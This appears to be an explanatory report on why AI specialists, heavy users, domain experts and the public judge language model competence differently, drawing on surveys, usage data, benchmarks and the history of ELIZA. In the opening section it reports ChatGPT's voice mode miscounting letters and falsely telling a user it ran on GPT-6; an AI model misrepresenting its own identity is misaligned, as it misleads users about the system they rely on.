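# Why expert and lay assessments of language model competence diverge

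## What is being judged, and who is judging

Language models are computer programs that produce text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have become ordinary tools for answering questions, drafting letters and writing software. Some people consider them the most capable machines anyone has built, while others see a shallow imitation of thought that fails on simple questions. Researchers have mostly studied this disagreement by comparing experts with lay people. But an "expert" may be someone who builds AI or someone who knows medicine, and the two may not agree.

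In September 2026, products under a single brand supported both views within about a week. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 13 September, the content creator Husk posted a video of himself asking ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, but the correct answer is four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the voice mode spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and still gave three. It also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model. An OpenAI employee later corrected this, saying that it was running on GPT-Live-1, an older model that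 can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question when it came out in July, and it answered two, according to *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026).

The video is good evidence about the product Husk was using, but not about the best model OpenAI sells. Few viewers could have known the difference. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had remarked in April that people naturally assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one, although the voice mode of that time ran on a much older and weaker model. He was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since joined its competitor Anthropic. Karpathy had contrasted the voice mode's blunders with the abilities of Codex, OpenAI's paid programming tool, which could work for an hour and coherently restructure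 an entire body of code. Landymore reasonably blames the companies for choosing to sell models of such different strength under one name.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers cut a very large body of text into short pieces and adjust the model's internal numbers so that, given any stretch of text, it assigns a higher probability to the piece that came next. After enough of this training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. To make it useful, the developers then have people rate its answers or a program check them, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer that scored well.

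A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. The working takes time and computing power, and it helps most on problems with several steps. A voice assistant cannot keep a caller waiting, so OpenAI uses one model to keep up the conversation and sends harder questions to a reasoning model in the background, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Software decides which questions are hard, and it apparently did not classify counting the letters in "seventeen" as one of them.

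An agent is a language model that has tools and is allowed to keep going. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. Software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both work this way. The same model can therefore look quite different in a chat window, where it gets one attempt and cannot check anything, and in a terminal, where it can run its own code, see it fail and try again.

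A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. The ranking depends on the tasks, so a score is less conclusive than it sounds. Lee reports an example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once several of them score near the maximum. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

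These are all frontier models, meaning the most capable available at a given date. The distinction matters in arguments about competence because many people who say what "AI" can or cannot do have not used a frontier model.

### Four questions

Someone who calls a language model good or useless may be judging what models can do now, how reliably they do it, whether they understand what they are doing, or whether they are good for society. People switch between these questions within a sentence, usually without noticing.

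The first two, capability and reliability, are the easiest to confuse. Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under good conditions, and reliability is how often it succeeds under ordinary ones. The gap between them can be large. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses software tests by METR, the non-profit where she works, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it. She reports that of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026, solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. One person could therefore correctly say that the model can do about three quarters of these long tasks, and another that it can be counted on for about a fifth.

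METR's best-known measure, the "50% time horizon", has the same ambiguity. METR defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. People often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. Cotra puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon would fail roughly half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a later METR update, from November 2026, in which models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the update, they still fall short of people where the work calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

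Reliability also varies between kinds of task, even within a single job. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI figures showing that the company's research agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder programming jobs involved in running models for users. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier.

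Understanding concerns what lies behind a model's performance rather than the performance itself, and philosophers dispute what would count as evidence for it. Someone can accept every figure above and still hold that a model understands nothing.

The question about society is even less directly about competence, yet it affects how people answer the others. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found wide gaps between AI experts and the public over employment, the economy and healthcare. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), job loss was the most common fear about AI, held by 64% of them. People would have little reason to fear losing jobs to models they considered incapable, so at least some of the public's hostility must rest on a fairly high opinion of what the models can do, or soon will.

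People can easily mistake a forecast of what AI "soon will" do for a description of what it does now. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and Anthropic's staff whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030; 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected it. Two people who disagree that much about 2030 will probably sound as if they disagree about the present too, whether or not they do.

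People can agree on the facts and still appear to disagree. In an invented example, Owen, who writes software for a shipping firm, and Ruth, who keeps the accounts of a small charity, watch an agent build a program that matches bank payments to ledger entries. The first two versions crash, the agent repairs them, and after forty minutes the third one works. Owen calls this astonishing, while Ruth says people make far too much of it.

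Owen and Ruth agree about what happened on the screen, and both would say that the agent can write such a program. They disagree about how much its mistakes matter. Owen is thinking of the two crashes, which did him no harm because they were obvious and the agent fixed them. Ruth is thinking of the 400 payments she has to match every month. If the program gets 2% of them wrong, that is eight errors, and she must check all 400 payments to find them before she signs the accounts. She also suspects that her trustees will see the demonstration and cut her hours, a worry Owen does not share. They could argue about whether AI is "really intelligent" without discussing either of these concerns.

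### Four groups of judges

The people judging differ at least as much as the questions. AI specialists build or study AI systems professionally. Some of them, at the large laboratories, work with new models for weeks before the public sees them (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *We're living in an AI twilight zone*). Heavy technical users may not know how a model works inside, but they pay for the best ones and use them all day for programming, mathematics or research. Domain specialists are experts in the field a task comes from, such as medicine or law, and may know nothing about AI. Lay people are experts in neither AI nor the task's field.

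In an October 2026 post, covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), Karpathy guessed that about 20 million people use frontier models for demanding projects and that perhaps 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. These are one person's estimates, and he belongs to the second group. Even if he is off by a factor of five, most people with an opinion about AI have formed it without either kind of experience.

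Whether someone is an expert or a lay person depends on the task. A cardiologist is a domain specialist when she reads a model's advice on heart failure and a lay person when she asks it about her lease. An AI researcher who reads the same medical advice knows a great deal about the model but may be unable to tell whether the dose is right.

The four groups therefore form six pairings, and each can diverge for its own reasons. AI specialists may rate models higher than lay people do because they use stronger ones, or because they are thinking about next year's models. A domain specialist could easily rate the same answer lower than a lay person does, since a pharmacist notices the wrong dose in a paragraph that a lay reader finds clear and well organised. The specialist could also rate it higher, since only a mathematician can see that a proof is remarkable. Heavy technical users and domain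 specialists in other fields may disagree because the models are better at some tasks than others. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy's April post described people who use the latest models professionally for programming, mathematics and research as talking past those who judge AI by weaker models and everyday questions.

Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In May 2026 George Hotz, a self-taught hacker who has worked on AI for years, wrote that bringing AI agents into software development would prove one of the most expensive mistakes in the industry's history. Karpathy holds nearly the opposite view. According to *AI编程引发硅谷两位AI天才激烈争论* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, both men had changed their minds after using the tools, in opposite directions. Hotz tried them at length and concluded that they produce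 a lot of bad code that looks fine. Karpathy had been dismissive of agents until he watched them finish his own tasks. Both men had technical knowledge and hands-on experience, which people usually recommend for correcting a mistaken view of AI, but they still disagreed. They were partly answering different questions, since Karpathy was judging whether the work gets done and Hotz was judging what condition it leaves the software in.

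### Two older observations

People misjudged machines long before language models existed, and they have always both overestimated and underestimated them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and whose most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, kept the words around it, swapped "I" for "you", and fitted the result into a ready-made phrase. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA might ask how long she had been unhappy. When it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply, such as an invitation to go on.

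People credited it with understanding anyway. Weizenbaum wrote in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He was appalled that some practising psychiatrists thought such a program could grow into an automatic form of therapy. This readiness to read a mind into fluent replies became known as the ELIZA effect. The gap then ran opposite to the one Karpathy describes, because the program's builder thought least of it and specialists in the field it imitated were among the enthusiasts. Designers still use this tendency. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* presents phrases like "mhmm" and "yeah" as a way for its voice model to show that it is paying attention.

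The opposite habit is the "AI effect", in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed in *Machines Who Think* (1979) that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, critics replied that this was not thinking. Chess is the usual example. For decades people treated it as one of the highest forms of human intellect, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many of them called it mere calculation.

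The critics had a point about chess. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, so people did learn from it that strong chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. But critics can give the same reply after any success, including one that ought to change someone's mind. Dellinger's article on the voice model contains a small example. He notes that most AI models can now count the r's in "strawberry", which earlier ones notoriously got wrong, and in the same sentence he wonders whether they really know the answer or whether their makers trained them on that question to avoid embarrassment.

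## Surveys of AI specialists and the public

In the most direct comparison so far, Sacher and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 members of Anthropic's staff in August 2026. The two groups gave similar accounts of what AI can do today, but disagreed about what it will be able to do by 2030 and how much time it saves. These results give little support to the common view that specialists know what the models can do and the public refuses to believe it, although Dellinger's doubt about "strawberry" fits that view.

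### Anthropic's staff and American adults

The polling company Morning Consult questioned the adults online, while Anthropic polled its staff internally. According to a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not any employer would use it, so it concerned capability rather than reliability.

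Staff and the public have basically the same idea of what AI can do now, according to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The wide gap between them over a Nobel-level discovery, 39% against 91%, concerns predictions for 2030.

People who think the models are useless, some of them vocal, do not seem to represent the average American. If they did, the questions about what AI can do now should have shown it. The agreement is fairly coarse, however, because the questions cover only eight broad tasks and will miss many of the successes and failures that people argue about. Someone can accept that AI writes emails as well as a professional without having any opinion on whether an agent can restructure a large program.

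The two groups also reported very different time savings from AI. Among American adults who use it at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. The groups could differ this much even if they think equally well of today's models, because the saving also depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose an AI takes two minutes to draft a report that would take a person an hour, and the draft is as good as a professional's. If the user then spends 25 minutes checking the figures, the job takes 27 minutes, nearly half the original time. A programmer whose automatic tests check a similar amount of work in five minutes would report a far bigger saving, though both users could truthfully say that AI does the task as well as a skilled person.

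Staff and the public also differed in estimating how much of their own work AI would be able to do by 2030. Employed adults estimated 28% on average, while staff estimated 75%. Over half of the staff expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers.

This second comparison is weaker evidence than the one about Nobel-level discoveries, because people were describing different jobs. A roofer who answers 5% and a programmer who answers 90% might have the same opinion of AI. IT之家 notes that American workers are more likely than Anthropic's staff to do manual or service work, and that people in skilled trades, production and transport gave the lowest estimates. Respondents in technology, business and finance expected AI to take on more. So some of the gap between 28% and 75% must come from the mix of occupations. Comparing programmers at Anthropic with programmers elsewhere would show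 how much of the gap remains within the same occupation.

Anthropic's staff also have an unusual experience of AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that these employees each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by the following May.

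Sacher and colleagues think the two groups diverge because of this experience, rather than because they hold different theories of the economy. They point out that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was almost equally strong. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the researchers, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI.

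But people who already believed in rapid progress were probably more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Their careers now depend on that progress, and a company that sells AI ran the survey. Asking new employees the same questions before they start and again a year later would help to separate the effect of experience from that of prior belief, which a single round of answers cannot do.

The public's expectations were high. The researchers used an economic model to calculate the 2030 growth rate implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff, compared with actual US growth of 2.2% in 2025. Zhou observes that the economy would double about every four and a half years at 17.1%. Respondents did not have to endorse these rates, and many might reject them if they saw them. Still, the adults' answers imply more than double the 2025 rate, which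 suggests that the public does not consider AI a fad.

Beliefs about time saved contributed more to the difference in implied growth than any other factor in the model. Much of the economic disagreement therefore seems to depend on how useful people expect AI to be in practice, not only on which tasks they think it can perform.

The survey's percentages may not match those for all Americans, because the respondents had signed up to an online panel, which leaves out people who do not use the internet. Morning Consult weighted the sample by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but this cannot correct for differences in interest in technology that these traits do not capture. If panel members know more about AI than other Americans do, the whole population may agree less closely with Anthropic's staff than the sample did.

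The treatment of uncertainty matters more. As *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* explains, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out when they calculated the results. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. If 12% of the adults were unsure about the Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who expected it would make up about 34% of the full sample; if 21% were unsure, they would make up about 31%. The calculation of economic growth loses still more people, since it includes only those who answered every question it needed. That left 3,259 adults, or roughly three in five of those whom Morning Consult had asked about 2030. (It asked the other half of the sample about 2027.)

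Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question, while the implied growth rate barely changed, at 5.6%. A figure that can move five points in a month is not very precise, but both results are far below 91%.

### How the public rates AI's present abilities

In a larger survey, YouGov directly asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over how well an AI tool could do each of 14 workplace tasks "today". Anthropic commissioned the survey for its Public Record, and YouGov conducted it in November and December 2025. Research ranked highest, with 75% rating AI as good as humans or better, and service and support ranked lowest, at 44%.

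Even the lowest of these figures indicates substantial confidence. Anthropic included "don't know" answers in these totals, so the percentages would be higher if it had excluded them, as Sacher and colleagues did.

The question is vague, however. "Research" might mean finding three suppliers of office chairs or designing a clinical trial, and "humans" might mean colleagues or leading experts. A respondent who thinks AI is better than her colleagues at finding suppliers may not think it is better than leading experts at designing clinical trials. The answers suggest that the public generally has a high opinion of AI at work, but they are poor evidence of where people think its limits lie.

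The low rating for service and support may reflect experience, since many people have argued with a company's automated assistant about a refund and fewer have watched a frontier model work through a scientific problem. The survey did not ask which systems people had in mind, and records of what they use are more direct evidence on that question.

People's opinion of AI's ability also differed from their willingness to work with it. On most of the 14 tasks, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own job. Nearly half wanted none even in research and data analysis, where people rated it most capable. Someone who rejects AI in their own work may therefore still think it does that work very well. However, people were more willing to accept AI in the kinds of work where they considered it more competent.

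Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that regular users may have learned to work alongside AI, or may have discovered its limitations. Their lower level of worry therefore doesn't show how competent they think the models are, because users who have discovered limitations would think less of AI, while those who have learned to work with it may think more of it.

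Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten percentage points more likely to be worried about job losses than those with a high-school education or less. Language models can already attempt much of the work that graduates do, so ignorance of AI is not a safe explanation for their greater worry.

### Pew's comparison and what it measures

An older comparison, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. On most subjects, the experts were far more hopeful than the public.

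| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---:|---:|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| It will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| It will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| It will be good for elections | 11% | 9% |
| It is very or extremely likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
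| It will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |

Most of these figures measure whether people expect AI to do good or harm, so they don't prove that the public underrates AI. In the row on elections, for example, 61% of the experts expected AI to make elections worse, so they hardly thought it too incompetent to affect them.

The item on productivity comes closer to a judgement of competence, and the gap there was very large, but answers to it also depend on what employers do with AI and whether workers can use it well. The public also tended to be less certain than the experts. On the overall effect on the country, 16% of the public and 6% of the experts were unsure, and a third of the public expected equal amounts of good and harm. Among those who expected either a mainly positive or a mainly negative effect, about a third of the public and nearly four fifths of the experts expected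 a positive one. Citing only the 17% of the whole public sample who expected a positive effect would therefore exaggerate the public's hostility.

Pew found that the gap between experts and the public varied by occupation. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Experts were much more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% to 33%) and lawyers (38% to 23%), while the public was more likely than experts to expect fewer jobs for teachers (43% to 31%).

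The difference between the two groups' ratings of AI seems to vary by question. Some differences may come from knowledge of the technology. Experts in 2024, for instance, would have known more than most people about self-driving vehicles. Others may come from different ideas about the work itself. A parent and a machine-learning researcher can agree on how well AI explains fractions but disagree about whether a school could manage with fewer teachers.

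On one item, the public expected more of AI than the experts did. 40% of American adults thought that AI would come to think on its own over the next 20 years, while 48% of the experts called this unlikely. "Thinking" is hard to define, and researchers' statements about machine understanding raise problems of their own. Still, the result counts against the view that knowing more about AI always raises a person's estimate of it.

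In an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, 62% thought AI would have a major effect on workers over 20 years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves. Perhaps people know of things that make their own jobs harder to automate, or perhaps they find it easier to imagine AI affecting somebody else's job. The same tendency may have lowered the public's estimates when Sacher and colleagues asked about respondents' own work.

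Pew sampled the public better than Anthropic did, because it used a panel that it recruits at random and that people cannot choose to join. Experts were harder to sample because, as Pew researcher Giancarlo Pasquini explained, no definitive list of AI experts exists. According to *What Do You Think About AI?*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, and included people who work on the business, social and ethical sides of AI.

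The choice of experts can change the headline figures. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country. The combined figure was 56%, so roughly three quarters of the respondents must have been men. Equal numbers of men and women with the same answers would have made it about 50%. Employer mattered less, with 63% of experts in private companies and 55% of those at universities giving positive answers.

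Anthropic's staff are a different kind of "expert" from those Pew surveyed, and neither group represents AI specialists in general. Anthropic's internal survey covered every department, so it presumably included salespeople and lawyers who use frontier models all day but don't build or study them. Pew's group would have included academics who study the ethics of AI and seldom use it for programming.

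Pew's experts were less likely than the public to expect job losses, but in the 2026 survey the specialists were more pessimistic about employment. Most of Anthropic's staff expected American unemployment, then 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected it to be around 8% or lower. The difference between the surveys doesn't show that specialists have changed their minds, because the surveys asked about different measures and periods, and models improved greatly in between.

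In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, called the difference between the public and people inside the AI industry "night and day". By then, Pew's surveys showed the public growing more apprehensive. Two of the main fears were that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could really control it.

### Knowledge of AI and enthusiasm for it

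Many people have opinions about chatbots without knowing roughly how they work. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, nearly half of Americans thought a chatbot answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database. Another sizeable group thought it follows a script of prepared replies. Only a minority chose the most accurate description, that it predicts which words should come next.

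The theory that a language model looks up its answers in a database is wrong, although many chatbots can now search the web before answering. People who hold this theory may overrate or underrate a model, depending on the task. They may trust an invented reference because a database would not make one up. They may also assume that a chatbot cannot solve a problem nobody has solved before, since no stored answer exists.

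People can also know that a product exists without knowing where they encounter it. In a British survey of 3,513 adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that governments might use AI to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits.

In several studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested how much people knew about AI and measured how receptive they were to using it. Those who knew less were typically more receptive. Tully and colleagues also asked people to guess the result, and most expected the opposite.

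The study attributed the link to a sense of magic, not to a higher opinion of AI's capability. People who did not know how AI worked were more likely to feel awe when it performed a task that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link was strongest for tasks of that kind.

This result is in tension with Pew's, in which the people who knew most about AI were also the most hopeful. But the two studies compared different people. Tully and colleagues compared ordinary consumers with different levels of knowledge, while Pew's experts had chosen AI as a profession and already had good reasons to think well of it. The studies also measured different attitudes, and a person can want to use a chatbot now while expecting AI to harm the country over 20 years.

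A University College London survey described in Communications of the ACM nevertheless found that AI researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, meaning that they attribute low trust to low knowledge of AI. Roshni Modhvadia, one of the researchers behind the British survey, disagrees and argues that people can form nuanced opinions about what AI will do to society without knowing the technical details. Tully and colleagues' findings also suggest a problem with using education to build trust, since teaching people that ChatGPT predicts words might make them less eager to use it without changing their opinion of what it can do.

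## Usage records: which models people meet

Experience using a language model may explain people's opinions of it better than knowledge of how it works. Karpathy argued this in his April 2026 post, responding to a remark that people are awed by AI in exact proportion to how much they use it to write code.

Karpathy suggests that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and have let it shape their view of AI too much. They laugh at invented facts and at clips of the voice mode, but they can't learn much from either about the newest paid agents. He adds that buying the best model would not necessarily change their minds, because recent progress has been greatest in programming, mathematics and research, where software can check an answer and business customers pay well. Someone who spends $200 a month and mostly asks for advice or help with letters would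 miss much of that progress. He thinks the people most impressed by AI both pay for the best agents and use them professionally for technical work.

This is a hypothesis, since Karpathy based it on posts in his own social media feed. The survey by Sacher and colleagues counts somewhat against it, because American adults described AI's present abilities much as Anthropic's staff did, and few of those adults can have used agents as heavily. Usage records can show how many people use weaker models and how many do technical work, but it is harder to establish whether this shapes their opinions.

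### Free and paid models

Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. Those figures date from February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. By early December, OpenAI was claiming over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, or about one in twelve. Some of the rise in the paying share may come from a change in counting, because the 50 million were individual subscribers and the 100 million may include business accounts.

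Payment is only a rough guide to which model someone uses. A person with no ChatGPT subscription may have a paid account at work, or may pay Anthropic instead. The free version has also improved since Karpathy wrote. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (数码速览, 2026) reports that on 10 August OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats, made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model and added a "Think" button for deeper reasoning. Anyone who gave up on ChatGPT before then could still hold an opinion that was fair when they formed it.

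For a long time, even people who had paid for a stronger model rarely used it. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu. That month, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with software that chose the model for them. Within days, the share of users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Willison (2025).

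These are daily figures, so the share who had ever tried a reasoning model must have been higher. They also come from the first days after a launch, when people are curious. Still, by these figures, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a typical day before GPT-5, although their subscription included one. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* also notes that only a small fraction of users regularly use reasoning modes.

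Automatic selection failed for part of GPT-5's launch day, and Altman admitted in another statement that Willison reproduced that the new model "seemed way dumber" as a result. People who found GPT-5 disappointing that day were right about the answers they received, but they had no easy way of knowing that a fault had sent their questions to the wrong model. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

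### Why the voice mode was weaker

The voice mode in Karpathy's example was weak because OpenAI had designed it to respond quickly. In the original version, one model turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. Users got answers from a frontier model, but OpenAI describes the result as slow and stilted. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in and produced sound directly. This reduced the delay but limited the answers to what the audio model could do, and OpenAI kept using that model while its text models improved. Willison pointed out that in April 2026 it still gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024.

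OpenAI replaced the old voice mode in July with GPT-Live, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model. Willison had mostly stopped using the old mode because it was too weak to help him develop ideas. He tried GPT-Live for a few weeks before its release and found it very impressive. Karpathy's example is therefore out of date, although GPT-Live still miscounted the letters in "seventeen".

Free users still get a smaller version by default, GPT-Live-1 mini, which in OpenAI's launch tests drew on GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for quick replies. Subscribers can choose a setting that uses the reasoning version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI counts more than 150 million people a week who speak to ChatGPT, including those who only dictate their messages. Voice mode may be the only form of AI that many of them talk about with friends.

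### What people use the models for

Karpathy's claim about technical work depends on how few people do it. Practical advice made up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests, writing 21% and help with coding only 4.6%, according to figures from OpenAI's data in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Information-seeking was another leading use, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

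Technical help, a category that covers calculation and data analysis as well as programming, fell from 12% of use in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, Quartz reported. This doesn't necessarily mean that people lost interest in using AI for technical work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the collection behind the recent figures, leaves out company accounts and Codex, so a programmer who moves from the chat window to Codex disappears from the data. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chat product.

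The percentages are also shares of messages, rather than of people or amounts of work. One instruction to an agent may start an hour of programming, while someone planning a dinner may send ten messages in five minutes. Because ChatGPT has grown so much, programmers could be sending it more messages than in 2024 even though their share of the total has fallen.

A survey avoids some of these problems by counting people. In June 2025, Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* surveyed 1,163 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. It found that 57% used generative AI for personal purposes, and 74% of those used it to search or browse the web. Only 21% used it at work. Of all respondents, 19% said that AI had made them more productive in their daily tasks, and 4% said significantly more. These figures are now a year and a half old, but they fit Karpathy's picture of a public that mostly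 uses AI for everyday questions.

Claude's users differ from ChatGPT's. Anthropic (2026) classified a sample of a million conversations from February for the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. On Claude's chat site, 35% of conversations involved tasks from computing and mathematical occupations. People who know AI mainly through Claude may therefore have quite different work in mind when they discuss it than people who know it mainly through ChatGPT.

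Technical users also tend to use stronger models. In a later edition, Anthropic reported that Opus, then the strongest of the model classes it compared, accounted for 54% of sessions in Claude Code but 10% of conversations in the chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work. This supports both parts of Karpathy's explanation but makes their effects hard to separate. If programmers think more highly of AI, the cause could be the stronger model, the kind of work, or Claude Code's ability to run a program and correct it.

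### How far heavy users exceed typical ones

People on the same subscription also differ greatly in how much they use it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares Plus subscribers by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces while working towards an answer. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. The heavier user also used almost three times as many per message, so the gap comes from harder questions or higher settings as well as more messages.

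OpenAI's own staff were further ahead, with the average employee using 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber and more than five times as many per message. This may overstate the gap, because it compares an average with a median and a few heavy users can raise an average. But the figures also leave out Codex, where OpenAI's programmers and researchers do much of their work, so they may understate how much reasoning staff use.

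Plus subscribers all have access to the same reasoning models, so differences in access cannot explain the sevenfold gap. The pattern also appears in companies that pay for ChatGPT. Among people who used their company's account at least monthly, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

OpenAI calls the gap between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang", and concludes that people need better access, skills and incentives. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a different interpretation by the technology analyst Benedict Evans. Evans argued that if people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most and cannot think what to do with it on an average day, it has not changed their lives. He suspected that OpenAI talked of a gap to avoid admitting that its product does not yet clearly meet a need most people have.

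The token counts cannot show which of these views is right, because they measure how much work a model did, not whether the answer was good or what the user thought of it. A bookkeeper who tried the reasoning mode twice, found it slow and went back to her spreadsheet would be recorded as a light user whether or not she had misjudged it.

### Daily life inside a laboratory

Some people use AI under very different conditions. Wilmers and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Anthropic averaged six agent hours for every employee hour across the whole company. A Korean summary of their study gives the ratio in its research organisation as 19 to 1. Both figures count only agents that employees directed themselves. Agents that ran entirely on their own would add to the total, according to a Chinese account of the study.

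The ratio of agent time to human time is better evidence of what employees see every day than of how much work gets done, since an agent can spend an hour on something useless. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier. In interactive sessions, agents spend roughly 80% of the time waiting for a person to reply. These employees see far more successes and failures than someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT for a recipe.

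Anthropic also has reasons to present its agents as productive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the framing of the study and the motives behind it, which Anthropic published in October, when a stock market listing seemed possible as soon as November. Their doubts apply more to the study's claims about hiring and output than to whether staff use agents constantly. People outside laboratories also use agents heavily. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

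### Do people get better results with experience?

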